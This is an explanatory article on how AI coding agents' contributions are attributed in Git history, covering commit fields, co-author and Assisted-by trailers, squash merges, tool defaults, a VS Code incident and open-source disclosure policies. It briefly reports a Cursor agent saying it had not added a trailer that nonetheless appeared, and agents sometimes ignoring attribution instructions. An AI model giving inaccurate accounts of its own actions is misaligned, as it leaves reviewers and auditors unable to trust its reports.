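# Attributing AI agents' code changes in version control and software provenance

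## What a Git commit records and what it leaves out

Git is a version control system, a program that stores successive states of a set of files, each with a note of who saved it, when and why. It dates from 2005, and most software projects now keep their code in it, usually through a hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab. The platform stores the shared copy of the repository, authenticates accounts and merges changes. Programmers read the history to find out why a line exists and whom to ask about it, and auditors read it to find out who is responsible. Both groups could mostly assume that the person named had typed the code, or had at least pasted it in.

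Coding agents break that assumption. A coding agent is a language model with tools that edits files, runs commands and often commits its own work. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism as a loop: a program sends the model the task, carries out any tool calls in the response (sometimes after asking the user for permission), appends the results and sends everything back, until the model's response marks the task as finished. They found that between 15 and 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted such agents to some extent in 2025. Earlier code completion tools left almost no trace in a repository. Agents do leave traces, but these have to fit into a record that Git's designers made for people.

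### The running example

Maya and Tom work on a small library. Maya runs a coding agent on her laptop and asks it for a date parser. The agent writes 40 lines in a new file and commits them. Maya reads the result, rewrites 8 of the lines and commits again. Tom assigns an issue asking for tests to a second agent, which runs on a provider's servers and adds 25 lines. Both changes go into one pull request (a proposal on the hosting platform to merge a set of commits into a branch), which Maya opened. The platform merges it as a single new commit, and a build service turns the result into a package and publishes it. Of the 65 new lines in the package, Maya's agent wrote 32, Tom's agent wrote 25, and Maya wrote 8.

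Maya's is a local agent, which runs on a developer's machine and uses that developer's Git settings, keys and platform login. Tom's is a cloud agent, which runs on a provider's servers and usually acts through its own account. Some products come in both forms. The difference is visible in GitHub search results. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues counted about 2.7 million matches for the no-reply address that Anthropic's Claude Code puts on commits, but only about 38,000 commits with "Claude" as the author. Claude Code ran mostly on developers' own machines at the time, and the gap suggests that nearly all of those commits name a person as author and mention the agent, if at all, further down.

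### Inside one commit

When Maya's agent commits the parser, Git writes an object like this one (with shortened identifiers):

```
tree 5f1c09e
parent a83e7b2
author Maya <maya@example.com> 1780322400 -0400
committer Maya <maya@example.com> 1780322400 -0400

Add date parser
```

The tree line identifies a complete snapshot of the project. A tree is a directory listing that holds the filename, file type and content identifier of each entry, and it can contain other trees. Unchanged files keep their old identifiers, so a commit that touches 2 files out of 1,000 stores only 2 new sets of contents. According to Git's manual, Git computes the difference between a commit and its predecessor from the two snapshots whenever someone asks to see it, and does not store the result. The "40 added lines" therefore come from a comparison, and the commit has no field where a tool could mark some lines as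 the agent's and others as Maya's.

The parent line links the snapshot to the commit before it. A repository's first commit has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a commit that merges separate lines of work has two or more.

The author and committer fields each contain a name, an email address and a time, written as seconds since the start of 1970 with an offset from UTC. By convention, the author is whoever wrote the change and the committer is whoever created that commit object. They differ, for example, when a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. The commit message is free text and follows a blank line. Git also allows optional fields, including a cryptographic signature, but no standard field is for a tool, a model or a prompt.

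### What the hash protects

The commit's own identifier, its hash, is not in the object, because Git computes it from the object. The handbook on Git's website gives the recipe. Git takes the object's type, a space, the size of the contents in bytes and a null byte, puts the contents after that, and runs the whole string through a hash function, SHA-1:

hash = SHA-1("commit" + space + size + null byte + contents)

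The output is 160 bits long, and Git prints it as 40 hexadecimal digits. Changing one letter of Maya's email address gives a different hash. So does changing one character in any file, since that changes the file's identifier, then the tree's, then the commit's. Because each commit contains its parent's hash, changing anything in the history also changes the hash of every later commit. Chacon (2026) points out in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that hashing the latest commit in effect also hashes the potentially millions of files, trees and commits behind it.

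This protection helps only someone who already holds the old hash. If a person rewrites history and recomputes all the hashes, the resulting repository is internally consistent, so others can detect the change only by comparing the repository with an earlier copy or a previously recorded hash.

SHA-1 is also vulnerable to attacks that produce two files with the same hash. Git's list of planned breaking changes cites several, including one from 2017 that produced two valid PDF files after about 2^63 operations. An attacker could in principle prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, get the harmless one reviewed and even signed, and swap in the other later. Git has defences against the known attacks, and version 3.0 will use the stronger SHA-256 by default for new repositories. That version was still some way off at the start of December 2026, when Nesbitt (2026), in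 *This Week in Source Control*, reported a first preview of Git 2.98, which its release notes place third from last before 3.0. Chacon thinks the switch will burden everyone heavily for almost no practical benefit, since nobody has demonstrated a practical exploit against Git. The dispute hardly matters for attribution, because a stronger hash function would not stop a commit from recording a false author name.

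A false author name is easy to enter because Git fills the author and committer fields from two configuration settings, `user.name` and `user.email`, which anyone can set to anything on their own machine. If Maya sets hers to Tom's name and address, her next commit will list Tom as author and committer. Git will accept the commit because it has no list of users to check against. The times come from the machine's clock or from whatever value the user supplies. A local agent's commit can carry a human name without any deception. When the agent runs `git commit` on Maya's laptop, Git reads Maya's settings and creates the object printed above.

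### Trailers

The commit message is free text, but Git recognises trailers, which are "Key: value" lines at the end of the message, such as `Signed-off-by: Alice <alice@example.com>`. Projects used trailers to credit reviewers and helpers long before agents existed, and coding tools now use keys such as `Co-authored-by` and `Assisted-by` to name an agent.

According to the manual page for Git's trailer command, Git treats the closing block of a commit message as trailers if every line has the right form, or if at least a quarter of the lines do and at least one is a trailer that Git generates or the user has configured. A person can type a trailer by hand. A command-line option, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that Git runs at a fixed moment, such as just before it completes a commit) can also add one automatically. In one of the manual's examples, a user types "Junio", and a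 script searches the project's history for an author of that name and adds a `Helped-by` line with his full name and email address, without any involvement from Junio.

So a trailer naming an agent has the same standing as the author field. It is a statement by whoever, or whatever, composed the message. The commit's hash covers the trailer, so adding or removing one later requires a new commit. While the work is still on Maya's laptop, though, that takes only a few seconds.

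### Finding who touched a line

Commits describe whole snapshots, but people usually want to know about a particular line. They can use `git blame`, which, according to Git's manual, annotates each line of a file with the revision that last modified it. Before the merge, blame gives a fairly good picture of Maya's branch, tracing 32 lines of the parser to the agent's commit and 8 to her own. But both commits list Maya as the author, so the reader needs another source to know that the earlier one was the agent's work.

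`git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line, however small the change. If Maya had only corrected a variable name in each of those 8 lines, `git blame` would still attribute them to her commit. According to an older copy of Git's manual, the command also gives no information about deleted or replaced lines, so a reader can see the agent's original version of the 8 lines only by comparing the two commits with `git diff`.

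The output of `git blame` can also depend on the reader's settings. According to Git's *blame options*, the `--ignore-rev` option makes blame treat a chosen commit as though it had never happened and attribute its lines to an earlier commit that changed the same line or nearby ones. Projects use this to skip bulk reformatting. Nesbitt notes that in the 2.98 preview, Git by default reads a list of commits to ignore from a file named `.git-blame-ignore-revs` if the working files include one. Any person or agent who can edit that file can then change what colleagues see when they run a plain `git blame`.

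### Pull requests and rewritten history

A pull request's discussion, its approvals and the account that merged it are stored in the hosting platform's database, outside Git's own data, so a copy of the repository does not include them. Unlike Git, the platform has a login. The *Source* requirements in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how trustworthy source and build records are, build on this. Under these requirements, the platform, which SLSA calls a source control system, should record each change to a branch, including the time, the new revision and who made the change.

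While a pull request is open, its commits are easy to replace. Git never changes a commit once it exists, so "editing" one means creating a new commit and moving the branch name to it. People do this in three common ways, and each affects attribution differently.

Amending replaces the latest commit with a new one that has the same parent. The new commit normally keeps the author field, but the message can be edited, so a trailer can disappear. The old commit stays on the machine for a while because Git keeps a log of where each branch used to point. Git does not share that log with other copies of the repository, and it may delete the old commit once the log entry expires. For some weeks, Maya's laptop may hold the only evidence that the trailer existed.

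Rebasing replays a series of commits on top of a different starting point, typically because the main branch has gained new commits. Each replayed commit keeps its author and message by default, but its parent and committer details change, so it gets a new hash. Any outside record that refers to the old hash then no longer matches any commit on the branch.

A squash merge discards the most information. The platform creates one new commit whose tree is the combined result and whose parent is the latest commit on the main branch, so the original commits are not among its ancestors. Depending on the project's settings, the platform composes the message from the pull request's title or from the original messages. The person merging can usually edit it, so trailers survive only if their text remains in the final message. The platform may keep the original commits attached to the pull request's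 page, but an ordinary copy of the main branch does not contain them. SLSA's rule on history requires that a protected branch move only to descendants of its current commit. The squashed commit is such a descendant, so a project can follow the rule and still lose the separation between Maya's work and the agents'.

Suppose nobody in the example adds a trailer, and the platform lists itself as committer of the squashed commit and Maya as author, because she opened the pull request. Plain Git then records the following.

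| Lines | Written by | Author field before the merge | Author field after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of the parser | Maya's local agent | Maya | Maya |
| 8 of the parser | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| 25 of tests | Tom's cloud agent | the agent's account | Maya |

After the merge, `git blame` traces all 65 lines to the same commit. Tom's name doesn't appear anywhere, before or after the merge. If Maya had made her 8 changes before the agent committed, even the original branch would have shown 40 lines in one commit, with no way to tell her changes from the agent's. A Git commit also contains no reference to packages that people later build from it, including the published package.

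### Four questions for an auditor

"Who wrote this code?" used to be a single question for most purposes. With agents, there are four questions: which lines an agent wrote, which agent and model wrote them, which account or key was used, and who gave the instruction.

Maya gave the instruction for the parser and used her own account, but an agent wrote most of the lines. An auditor who confirms that her account pushed the code learns nothing about who wrote it. The agent's own account pushed the tests, so before the merge an auditor can tell that an agent wrote all 25 lines and can probably guess the product from the account's name. The model behind that product may have changed the week before, and the commit would not show it. The commit also doesn't identify Tom, who appears only in the platform's log as the person who assigned the issue. If a stranger wrote the issue's text, the question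 of who gave the instruction may not have a single answer.

The best evidence on most of these points is the session log, the record of one agent run with its prompts, tool calls and outputs. The log is kept on Maya's laptop or on the provider's servers, and a commit links to it only if a tool or a person adds the link to the commit message.

Signatures allow stronger records than Git's plain text fields. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder produced the signature and that the data has not changed since. A signed commit carries a signature over its own contents, which ties it to a key, though Maya's agent may be able to use Maya's key. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a software artifact or a source revision, for example that a certain account merged a certain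 commit after a review. It usually sits outside the commit and refers to it by hash. The in-toto framework defines the common format for attestations. SLSA describes a platform's attestations about its own revisions as statements of fact from that platform's perspective, so a reader has to trust the platform as well as check the signature.

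## Co-author trailers and how coding tools add them

The `Co-authored-by` trailer began as a way for people to share credit. Git's author field holds only one name, so when two programmers write a change together, they name the second in a line at the end of the commit message. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* traces the convention to pair programming on GitHub and notes that GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all show co-authors' pictures next to the main author's.

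Because the platforms already displayed these lines, a vendor could get its product shown beside a commit just by adding text to the message. Suppose Maya's local agent is Claude Code with its default settings, running the model Claude Opus 5.5. The commit that adds the parser then has this message:

```
Add date parser

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

GitHub matches the email address to an account. According to Vaughan, the address that OpenAI's Codex uses leads to a bot account, whose picture appears with the commit. VelvetShark points out in *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author* that GitHub also lists Claude among a repository's contributors. GitHub has only matched an address in the text, though the result can look like something it has verified. Maya could type the same line under code she wrote alone and get the same picture.

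A co-author trailer sometimes names the person rather than the tool. Commits from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A search for co-authors in a repository's history can therefore return both people and tools.

### Who or what writes the line

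In Claude Code and Codex, the model writes the trailer because the program that runs it includes an instruction to do so. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, if the user has given Claude Code other rules about attribution, for example in a project's `CLAUDE.md` file, the model follows those instead, unless an administrator has set the trailer in the organisation's managed settings. So Maya can stop the trailer with one sentence, without changing the tool's settings. A commenter on adithyassekhar's Hacker News thread, *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, had a standing rule of this kind for Claude and had also rewritten the project's history to remove existing trailers.

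The model can also leave the trailer out. Vaughan reports that OpenAI's developers first tried to add the Codex trailer with a Git hook, then settled on instructions to the model in February 2026. He thinks the model follows these instructions most of the time, but not always. Users can also change the trailer's wording. The example in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* replaces the Codex name with "Jane Doe" and her email address. With that setting, an agent's commit would credit a person who may never have seen the code.

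Other agents' software changes the commit command before running it, instead of relying on the model to add the trailer. Open Agent Tools' *Source code for oats.git.coauthor* contains a function that finds the message in each `git commit` command and appends a trailer. Cursor's command-line agent seems to do something similar. *Cursor CLI ignores attribution config settings* reports the trailer on commits where, by the agent's own account, it had not added one. In *Agent CLI does not listen to attribution rules*, a user had the agent write itself a rule against the trailer, but the trailer still appeared.

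With this method, it matters less if the model omits the trailer, but the software has to recognise every form a commit command can take. In December 2025 afarber (2025), a contributor to Alibaba's agent Qwen Code, fixed a bug that had left out the trailer whenever the command began by changing directory, as in `cd /path && git commit`. That is an ordinary way to write the command, so the bug probably affected many commits. Users can also change the trailer in some tools. Open Agent Tools, for example, reads the trailer's text from an environment variable, which users can set on their own machines.

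A team can avoid the parsing problem with a Git hook that adds the trailer to every commit. Vaughan offers a short script for this and recommends it to regulated companies that want a guaranteed audit trail. The script runs no matter who makes the commit, so it labels all agent commits but also human ones. Maya's own 8-line correction, for example, would get a Codex trailer.

In the third method, the editor tracks which edits came from its AI features and adds the trailer when the user commits through its interface. No agent has to make the commit or even be running. The user may have typed nearly everything, so the vendor must decide how much AI involvement deserves a credit, and the tracking must work. Visual Studio Code had problems with both the crediting decision and the tracking.

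### The Visual Studio Code incident

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's code editor, and Copilot is its AI assistant. In March 2026, VS Code 1.110 introduced `git.addAICoAuthor`, a setting, off by default, that could add a Copilot trailer to commits containing AI-generated code.

It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Microsoft merged a change to that default on 16 April, switching it from `off` to `all`. The `all` option covers any interaction with AI, including inline completions, which are suggestions that appear as a programmer types and can be accepted with the Tab key. The new default reached users in version 1.117.

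The user adithyassekhar noticed the trailer only after a pull request was open, and at first believed that no AI had been involved. VS Code had added it because of a single accepted suggestion, which corrected a typo in a changelog. Another commenter got the trailer after autocomplete changed one variable name, and argued that by this standard every tool that reformats code should be a co-author. It's FOSS reports that the trailer did not appear in the editor's commit message box because VS Code added it afterwards, so users had no chance to catch it before committing.

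It's FOSS cites developers who had turned off the AI features by setting `chat.disableAIFeatures` to true and still found the trailer. One commenter in the Hacker News thread got no trailer when testing with autocomplete off or unused, so the fault evidently did not occur on every machine. But Microsoft's eventual fix included a correction to the detection code, which supports the complaints.

Version 1.118 followed on 29 April. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) describes the trailer as on by default "for chat and agent workflows", which leaves out inline completions. These notes announced the feature one version after it had started to affect commits, but the list of highlights at the top of the page omitted it. One Hacker News commenter thought the omission was deliberate.

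Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft engineer who had approved the April change, then apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He said some customers expect such labels and many similar tools add them. Version 1.119 set the default back to `off`. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reported that developers were still unhappy the bug had reached a released version.

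Turning the setting off did not remove the line from existing commits. Codec developers at 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to replace the message of commit `bbbd2962`, which credited Copilot by mistake. Correcting the message requires replacing that commit and any commits built on top of it, so many teams would probably rather keep the wrong line. An auditor who finds a Copilot trailer from the spring of 2026 therefore can't be sure that Copilot wrote anything, and the commit does not record which version of the editor produced it.

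### Current defaults and off-switches

The table gives the settings for the four products. The Codex entry follows OpenAI's sample configuration as of May 2026, and the entry for Cursor's local agents combines Cursor's documentation with replies from its support staff.

| Tool | Default on commits | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Co-Authored-By:` with the model's name | `"attribution": false`, or an empty `attribution.commit` |
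| OpenAI Codex | Nothing, unless the user enables `codex_git_commit` | Leave that feature off, or set `commit_attribution` to an empty string |
| Cursor, local agents | `Made-with: Cursor` | A switch in the editor's settings, and `attribution.attributeCommitsToAgent: false` for the command-line agent |
| Cursor, cloud agents | Cursor as author or co-author | No switch, according to support staff in mid-2026 |
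| VS Code | Nothing since version 1.119 | `git.addAICoAuthor` set to `off` |

Claude Code's trailer is the most informative of these because it names a model. Anthropic specifies that this is the model in use when the commit is made, or the subagent's model if a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) makes the commit. If Maya switched models between writing the parser and committing it, the trailer would name the second one. When Claude Code can't confirm the exact version, it writes only "Claude", and when a user has connected it to another company's model, it writes "Claude Code". The Codex text is fixed. Vaughan notes that a team can add a model's name to it, but has to edit the setting each time it changes models.

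Sources disagree on whether Codex adds a trailer by default. Vaughan describes the line as present whenever the user has not set `commit_attribution`, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists no further condition. According to the sample configuration, however, the key has an effect only when `codex_git_commit` is enabled, and the file shows that feature as false. Consistent with this, the user who posted *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?* was analysing AI-assisted contributions and found Claude's trailers on many commits but no marker on those from Codex. A missing trailer is therefore weak evidence that a person, rather than Codex, wrote the code.

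Cursor's attribution settings differ by agent. According to a support reply in *Attribution settings not working*, the editor and the command-line agent each have their own opt-out, but the version built into the JetBrains and Zed editors ignores the opt-out because of a known bug. Users had no setting to turn off attribution for cloud agents. A reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* says these agents commit under the name "Cursor Agent" and list the user as co-author, while a reply in *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations* says they add a `Co-authored-by: Cursor` line. Support staff suggested using a hook to strip the line, or a squash merge or amended commit to change the author.

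Cursor's `Made-with` line is a valid Git trailer, but the platforms rely on `Co-authored-by` to display co-authors, so they won't show Cursor as one. A search for AI co-authors will miss the line too.

A company that wants every agent commit labelled needs a setting that its developers cannot override. Claude Code reads its settings from five levels, which Anthropic ranks from highest to lowest priority: managed settings, the command line, a developer's private file for the project, the team's shared project file, and the developer's general file. If the team's shared file keeps the trailer on, a developer can still turn it off in their private file. Only managed settings, which an administrator deploys, prevent this. According to Vaughan, Codex had no equivalent for attribution in March 2026, so engineers could disable the trailer whatever their employer's policy was.

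Even managed settings control only what the tool does, so Maya can still amend the message before she pushes. Turning trailers off doesn't change old commits, as VelvetShark points out for Claude Code. If trailers stop appearing in a project's history on a certain date, the reason may be only that somebody edited a settings file.

### What a trailer can't express

A co-author trailer doesn't record how much the co-author contributed. In *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, a discussion on the FreeBSD forum, one participant asked, "Co-author at what percentage?" During the VS Code incident, a corrected typo and an entire generated file would have received the same line. The convention worked reasonably well for pairs of programmers because people decided case by case whether a colleague's help deserved a mention, but software that adds the line to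 anything above a fixed threshold doesn't make that judgement.

A trailer also applies to a whole commit. Maya's first commit happens to contain only the agent's 40 lines, so the trailer is accurate. If she had rewritten her 8 lines before the agent committed, the trailer would cover those too.

Jamie Tanna, who works on the dependency-update tool Renovate, describes his attempts at more precise attribution in *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code*. He marked individual functions with a comment naming the model that wrote them, but found this cumbersome to maintain because later edits could replace most of the marked code. He now writes a trailer by hand for each commit, with the model's name in place of a person's and an email address that indicates the provider. When the trailer is too vague, he explains the rest in prose. For example, he notes in one commit message that Claude Sonnet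 4.5 compiled most of a list of suspicious Unicode characters, so readers can see what the model contributed and roughly how much. This approach depends on the author being willing to write such details.

Tanna has a legal reason for the effort. He recalls that Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against enterprise users of Copilot only if they kept records of its use, possibly down to the line. He is not a lawyer and is unsure of the exact terms. If line-level records are required, the standard trailer would not be enough.

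A co-author trailer also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code. Maya read all 40 lines before she changed 8, but the trailer would be the same if she had never opened the file. Some projects use other trailers, such as `Signed-off-by` to take responsibility and `Assisted-by` to disclose a tool.

The trailer also doesn't record the instruction. A reader who sees Maya in the author field and Claude in the trailer will guess, correctly in this case, that Maya told Claude to write a date parser. But the same two names would appear if she had asked for something else and the agent had added the parser unprompted. Anthropic provides a second trailer, `Claude-Session`, that links to the session, but only for cloud sessions and local sessions that the user controls remotely.

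### Trailers after a squash merge

If Tom's agent is the Copilot cloud agent, it lists him as co-author of the commit with the tests. The branch's three commits then give a fairly good record of who did what. The first has Maya as author and Claude in the trailer, the second has Maya alone, and the third has Copilot as author and Tom in the trailer.

Maya squashes the pull request. If the platform joins the three messages together and she leaves the text as it is, the new commit lists her as author and has a message like this:

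```
Add date parser and tests

* Add date parser

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>

* Handle two-digit years

* Add tests for date parser

Co-authored-by: Tom <tom@example.com>
```

Both names have survived, but neither is tied to a particular change any more. Before the merge, Claude's trailer covered 40 lines, all written by Claude. It now covers 65, of which Claude wrote 32. Tom appears to have written code with Maya, though he only assigned an issue. Copilot wrote 25 lines but isn't listed, because the squash discarded the author field containing its name. It would be listed only if the platform added a co-author trailer for each original author.

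Git looks for trailers in the closing block of a message, and Claude's line is now in the middle. A program that follows Git's rule will find Tom's trailer but miss Claude's, while a plain text search will find both. Two audits of the same repository could therefore count different numbers of AI-assisted commits. Moving all the trailers to the end would fix the count but still not show which lines of code each co-author wrote. If Maya keeps only the title, as many people do to keep the history tidy, the commit on the main branch will have no trailers.

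Renovate squashes its pull requests, so one AI-assisted commit associates the whole pull request with AI. Tanna accepts this, and his remedy is to keep pull requests small. If Maya had submitted the parser separately, Claude's trailer would be a much better approximation, because it would cover 40 lines after the squash, 32 of them written by Claude. A team can also merge without squashing and keep the original commits.

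Leaving the details on the pull request's page is riskier than putting them in the commit. Tanna prefers labels in commits because information on a platform stays behind when a project moves, as when the programming language Zig left GitHub.

### Projects that reject the trailers

ComfyUI, an open-source program for generating images, deliberately keeps AI co-authors out of its commits. In March 2026 it added an automatic check to its pull requests. The commit message *ci* (Byrne, 2026) describes a script that scans every commit in a pull request for `Co-authored-by` lines from known coding agents, including Claude, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Devin. If the script finds one, the check fails and shows the contributor how to remove the line by rebasing.

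Byrne's message gives no reason for the rule, but people elsewhere have given several for disliking the trailers. In *Allow Disabling Cursor as Co-Author In Cloud Agents*, users argue that the engineer who reviews and ships a change is responsible for it, and that naming a tool as author misleads colleagues who later investigate an incident. They also complain that the trailers distort contribution statistics. Tanna touches on a more practical concern, which is that some projects require each contributor to sign a licence agreement. He puts his own email address in his AI trailers partly so that he can sign for the code himself.

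The users' first argument is persuasive as a point about responsibility, but readers may still have a use for knowing where the code came from. Another participant in the Hacker News thread wanted AI-written projects to be easy to recognise, and Vaughan suggests that a team could require two human approvals for any pull request with a Codex trailer. That policy works only if contributors leave the trailer in.

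As Byrne describes it, ComfyUI's check detects only the label, not the agent's involvement. A contributor who follows the instructions can resubmit the same code, and it will pass. Code from an agent that never added a trailer will also pass, as will code from Cursor's editor, whose default line begins with `Made-with`.

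## Project rules on disclosing AI help and taking responsibility

Many open-source projects asked contributors to take written responsibility for their patches long before agents existed. A person does this by adding a `Signed-off-by` trailer, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the Linux kernel project introduced in 2004.

A person who signs off certifies that they created the contribution, "in whole or in part", and have the right to submit it under the project's licence; that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it; or that they received it from another person who certified one of these and have not changed it. In every case they accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely. The certificate concerns the right to submit the code and has no clause on testing,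 quality or tools.

A sign-off is a line of text, not a cryptographic signature. Running `git commit -s` fills in the line from the user's Git settings, so if Maya's agent runs that command, the commit gets her sign-off whether or not she decided to give it.

The certificate is hard to apply to code written by agents. Maya can't use the third option for her agent's code, because an agent is not a person and can't certify anything. The first option suits the parser, which Maya partly rewrote, better than the 25 lines of tests that Tom's agent wrote alone. The certificate doesn't define how far a person "creates" code that they only requested and reviewed.

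A sign-off survives a squash merge better than a co-author trailer. If Maya signs off on the squashed commit, she takes responsibility for all 65 lines, and her sign-off can be true no matter who wrote them.

### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by` because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Under the same document, an agent that finds and fixes a bug must commit the fix without a sign-off, state what it could not build or test, and leave the result to the person who will report it, without ever sending anything itself.

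In December 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin posted the patch that created this document, after a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 senior developers. Levin also had the kernel's README point to it so that coding agents could find and follow the rules. The document was part of Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to write something down but had not committed to enforcing it.

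The original version also asked contributors to disclose AI help, in this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The document's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, in which the last two names are conventional code-analysis tools. Contributors were not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors. Under this rule, Maya's first commit would have had a message like this:

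```
Add date parser

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5
Signed-off-by: Maya <maya@example.com>
```

The first trailer names the tool and the second names the person who answers for the result.

The document said that contributions "should" include the tag, but Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, treated it as an obligation. In March 2026 he posted *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* (Corbet, 2026), which put a pointer to the rule in the main guide for contributors, hoping that a few more of them would see it.

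### The dispute over model names

On 1 July 2026 the kernel maintainer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model names with a generic `Assisted-by: LLM`. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) complained that the project's history had begun to work like a free advertising platform for AI companies and their proprietary products. He couldn't see what the project gained from the detail, and asked whether anyone planned to publish statistics on the most popular models. Reviewers would still know from the generic tag to look carefully. He preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because he thought most people outside the core group of contributors ignored the rule.

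The next day, Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, posted a patch that would have done that, titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Layton, 2026). He said in a later message that he had no strong preference but wanted to know what the data was for. If the project did want structured data, the purpose of the data should determine its format.

Other developers wanted the tag to focus more on the work done than on the product used. A participant quoted by Pinchart (2026) gave examples ranging from `Assisted-by: LLM # translate commit message` to an admission that the model had done everything and the submitter understood none of it. Brauner replied that each part of the kernel could set its own rules if its maintainers needed such detail.

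On 22 July Corbet reposted Brauner's patch with a shorter explanation. He was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set this kind of policy, and he wanted to see a consensus first. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing `Assisted-by` tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the generic wording would end the practice. A contributor could therefore follow the rule and have the tag kept only in the mailing list's archive, not in the kernel's history.

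Konstantin Ryabitsev offered a variant he had already used in one of his own projects: `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. These notes describe how the model helped without naming it, and Ryabitsev (2026) had found it fairly easy to teach an agent to add them. He didn't ask for them to be part of Brauner's patch. By September the kernel's published rules included Brauner's generic wording but no list of uses.

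### How the kernel dropped the tag

The generic tag lasted only a few months. At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the developers agreed to abandon `Assisted-by`, and Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision. Of the 18,533 non-merge changes in the development of Linux 7.3, 1,884 carried the tag, or about 10 percent. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that around 90 percent of contributors were using language models. His figure is a share of contributors, not changes, so the two aren't directly comparable, but nobody at the summit seems to have thought that 10 percent was close to the truth.

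Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters it, thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools and worried that a mandatory tag might scare them away. Corbet told attendees at the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it.

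Laurent Pinchart objected on the mailing list that the project still needed to set expectations about AI use. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Torvalds replied that by the same logic developers should give up compilers and write assembly code to prove they understand their programs. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. But Pinchart had asked for disclosure, and a disclosure rule doesn't stop anyone from using a tool, so Torvalds's reply partly answered a position Pinchart hadn't taken.

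Levin's patch had not yet been merged in mid-October, but by early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had an attribution section. It still bans agents from signing off and lists the submitter's duties.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a summit report by the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. LWN reported in August 2025 that Ryabitsev had suggested the same in the first round of the debate. The kernel has separate guidelines on tool-generated content, which Linuxiac says would not change. Under these guidelines, contributors should disclose which tools they used and which parts of the contribution the tools affected, and include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code.

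A contributor who follows those guidelines discloses far more than the tag did. Maya could write in her cover letter that Claude produced the parser from one prompt and that she then rewrote the handling of two-digit years. But Git doesn't store cover letters, so an auditor with only a copy of the repository would see her name and sign-off and would have to search the mailing list's archive for the rest.

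### Fedora, Apache and projects with stricter rules

Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy on AI-assisted contributions in October 2025. It also makes contributors responsible for everything they submit. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution is unchanged tool output. They should disclose other uses where the information might help, and needn't mention routine corrections of grammar and spelling. For work in Git, the policy recommends an `Assisted-by` trailer, and its examples include a named model and "generic LLM chatbot".

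Both of the agents' changes would meet Fedora's threshold, since 32 of the parser's 40 lines and all 25 lines of tests are unchanged agent output. The threshold relies on the contributor's judgement, but it would exclude the corrected typo that got a Copilot trailer in Visual Studio Code.

The Apache Software Foundation leaves the choice to each of its several hundred open-source projects. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft, recommends naming the human who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if a model drafted some of the code. It cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 decision by a US appeals court that only natural persons can be authors under copyright law. The draft still accepts `co-authored-by: Claude` as a provenance record that makes no legal claim. It also describes a proposed `ai-assisted-by` trailer, which avoids suggesting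 that the tool is a legal author. Because projects can use different forms, anyone counting AI-assisted commits across Apache has to search for all of them.

Some projects restrict AI-generated code itself. It's FOSS notes that Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, an operating system, classes such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers. A contributor to either project who discloses AI help may have the patch rejected, which gives them a stronger reason to hide that help than the kernel's tag does.

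### What each format is good for

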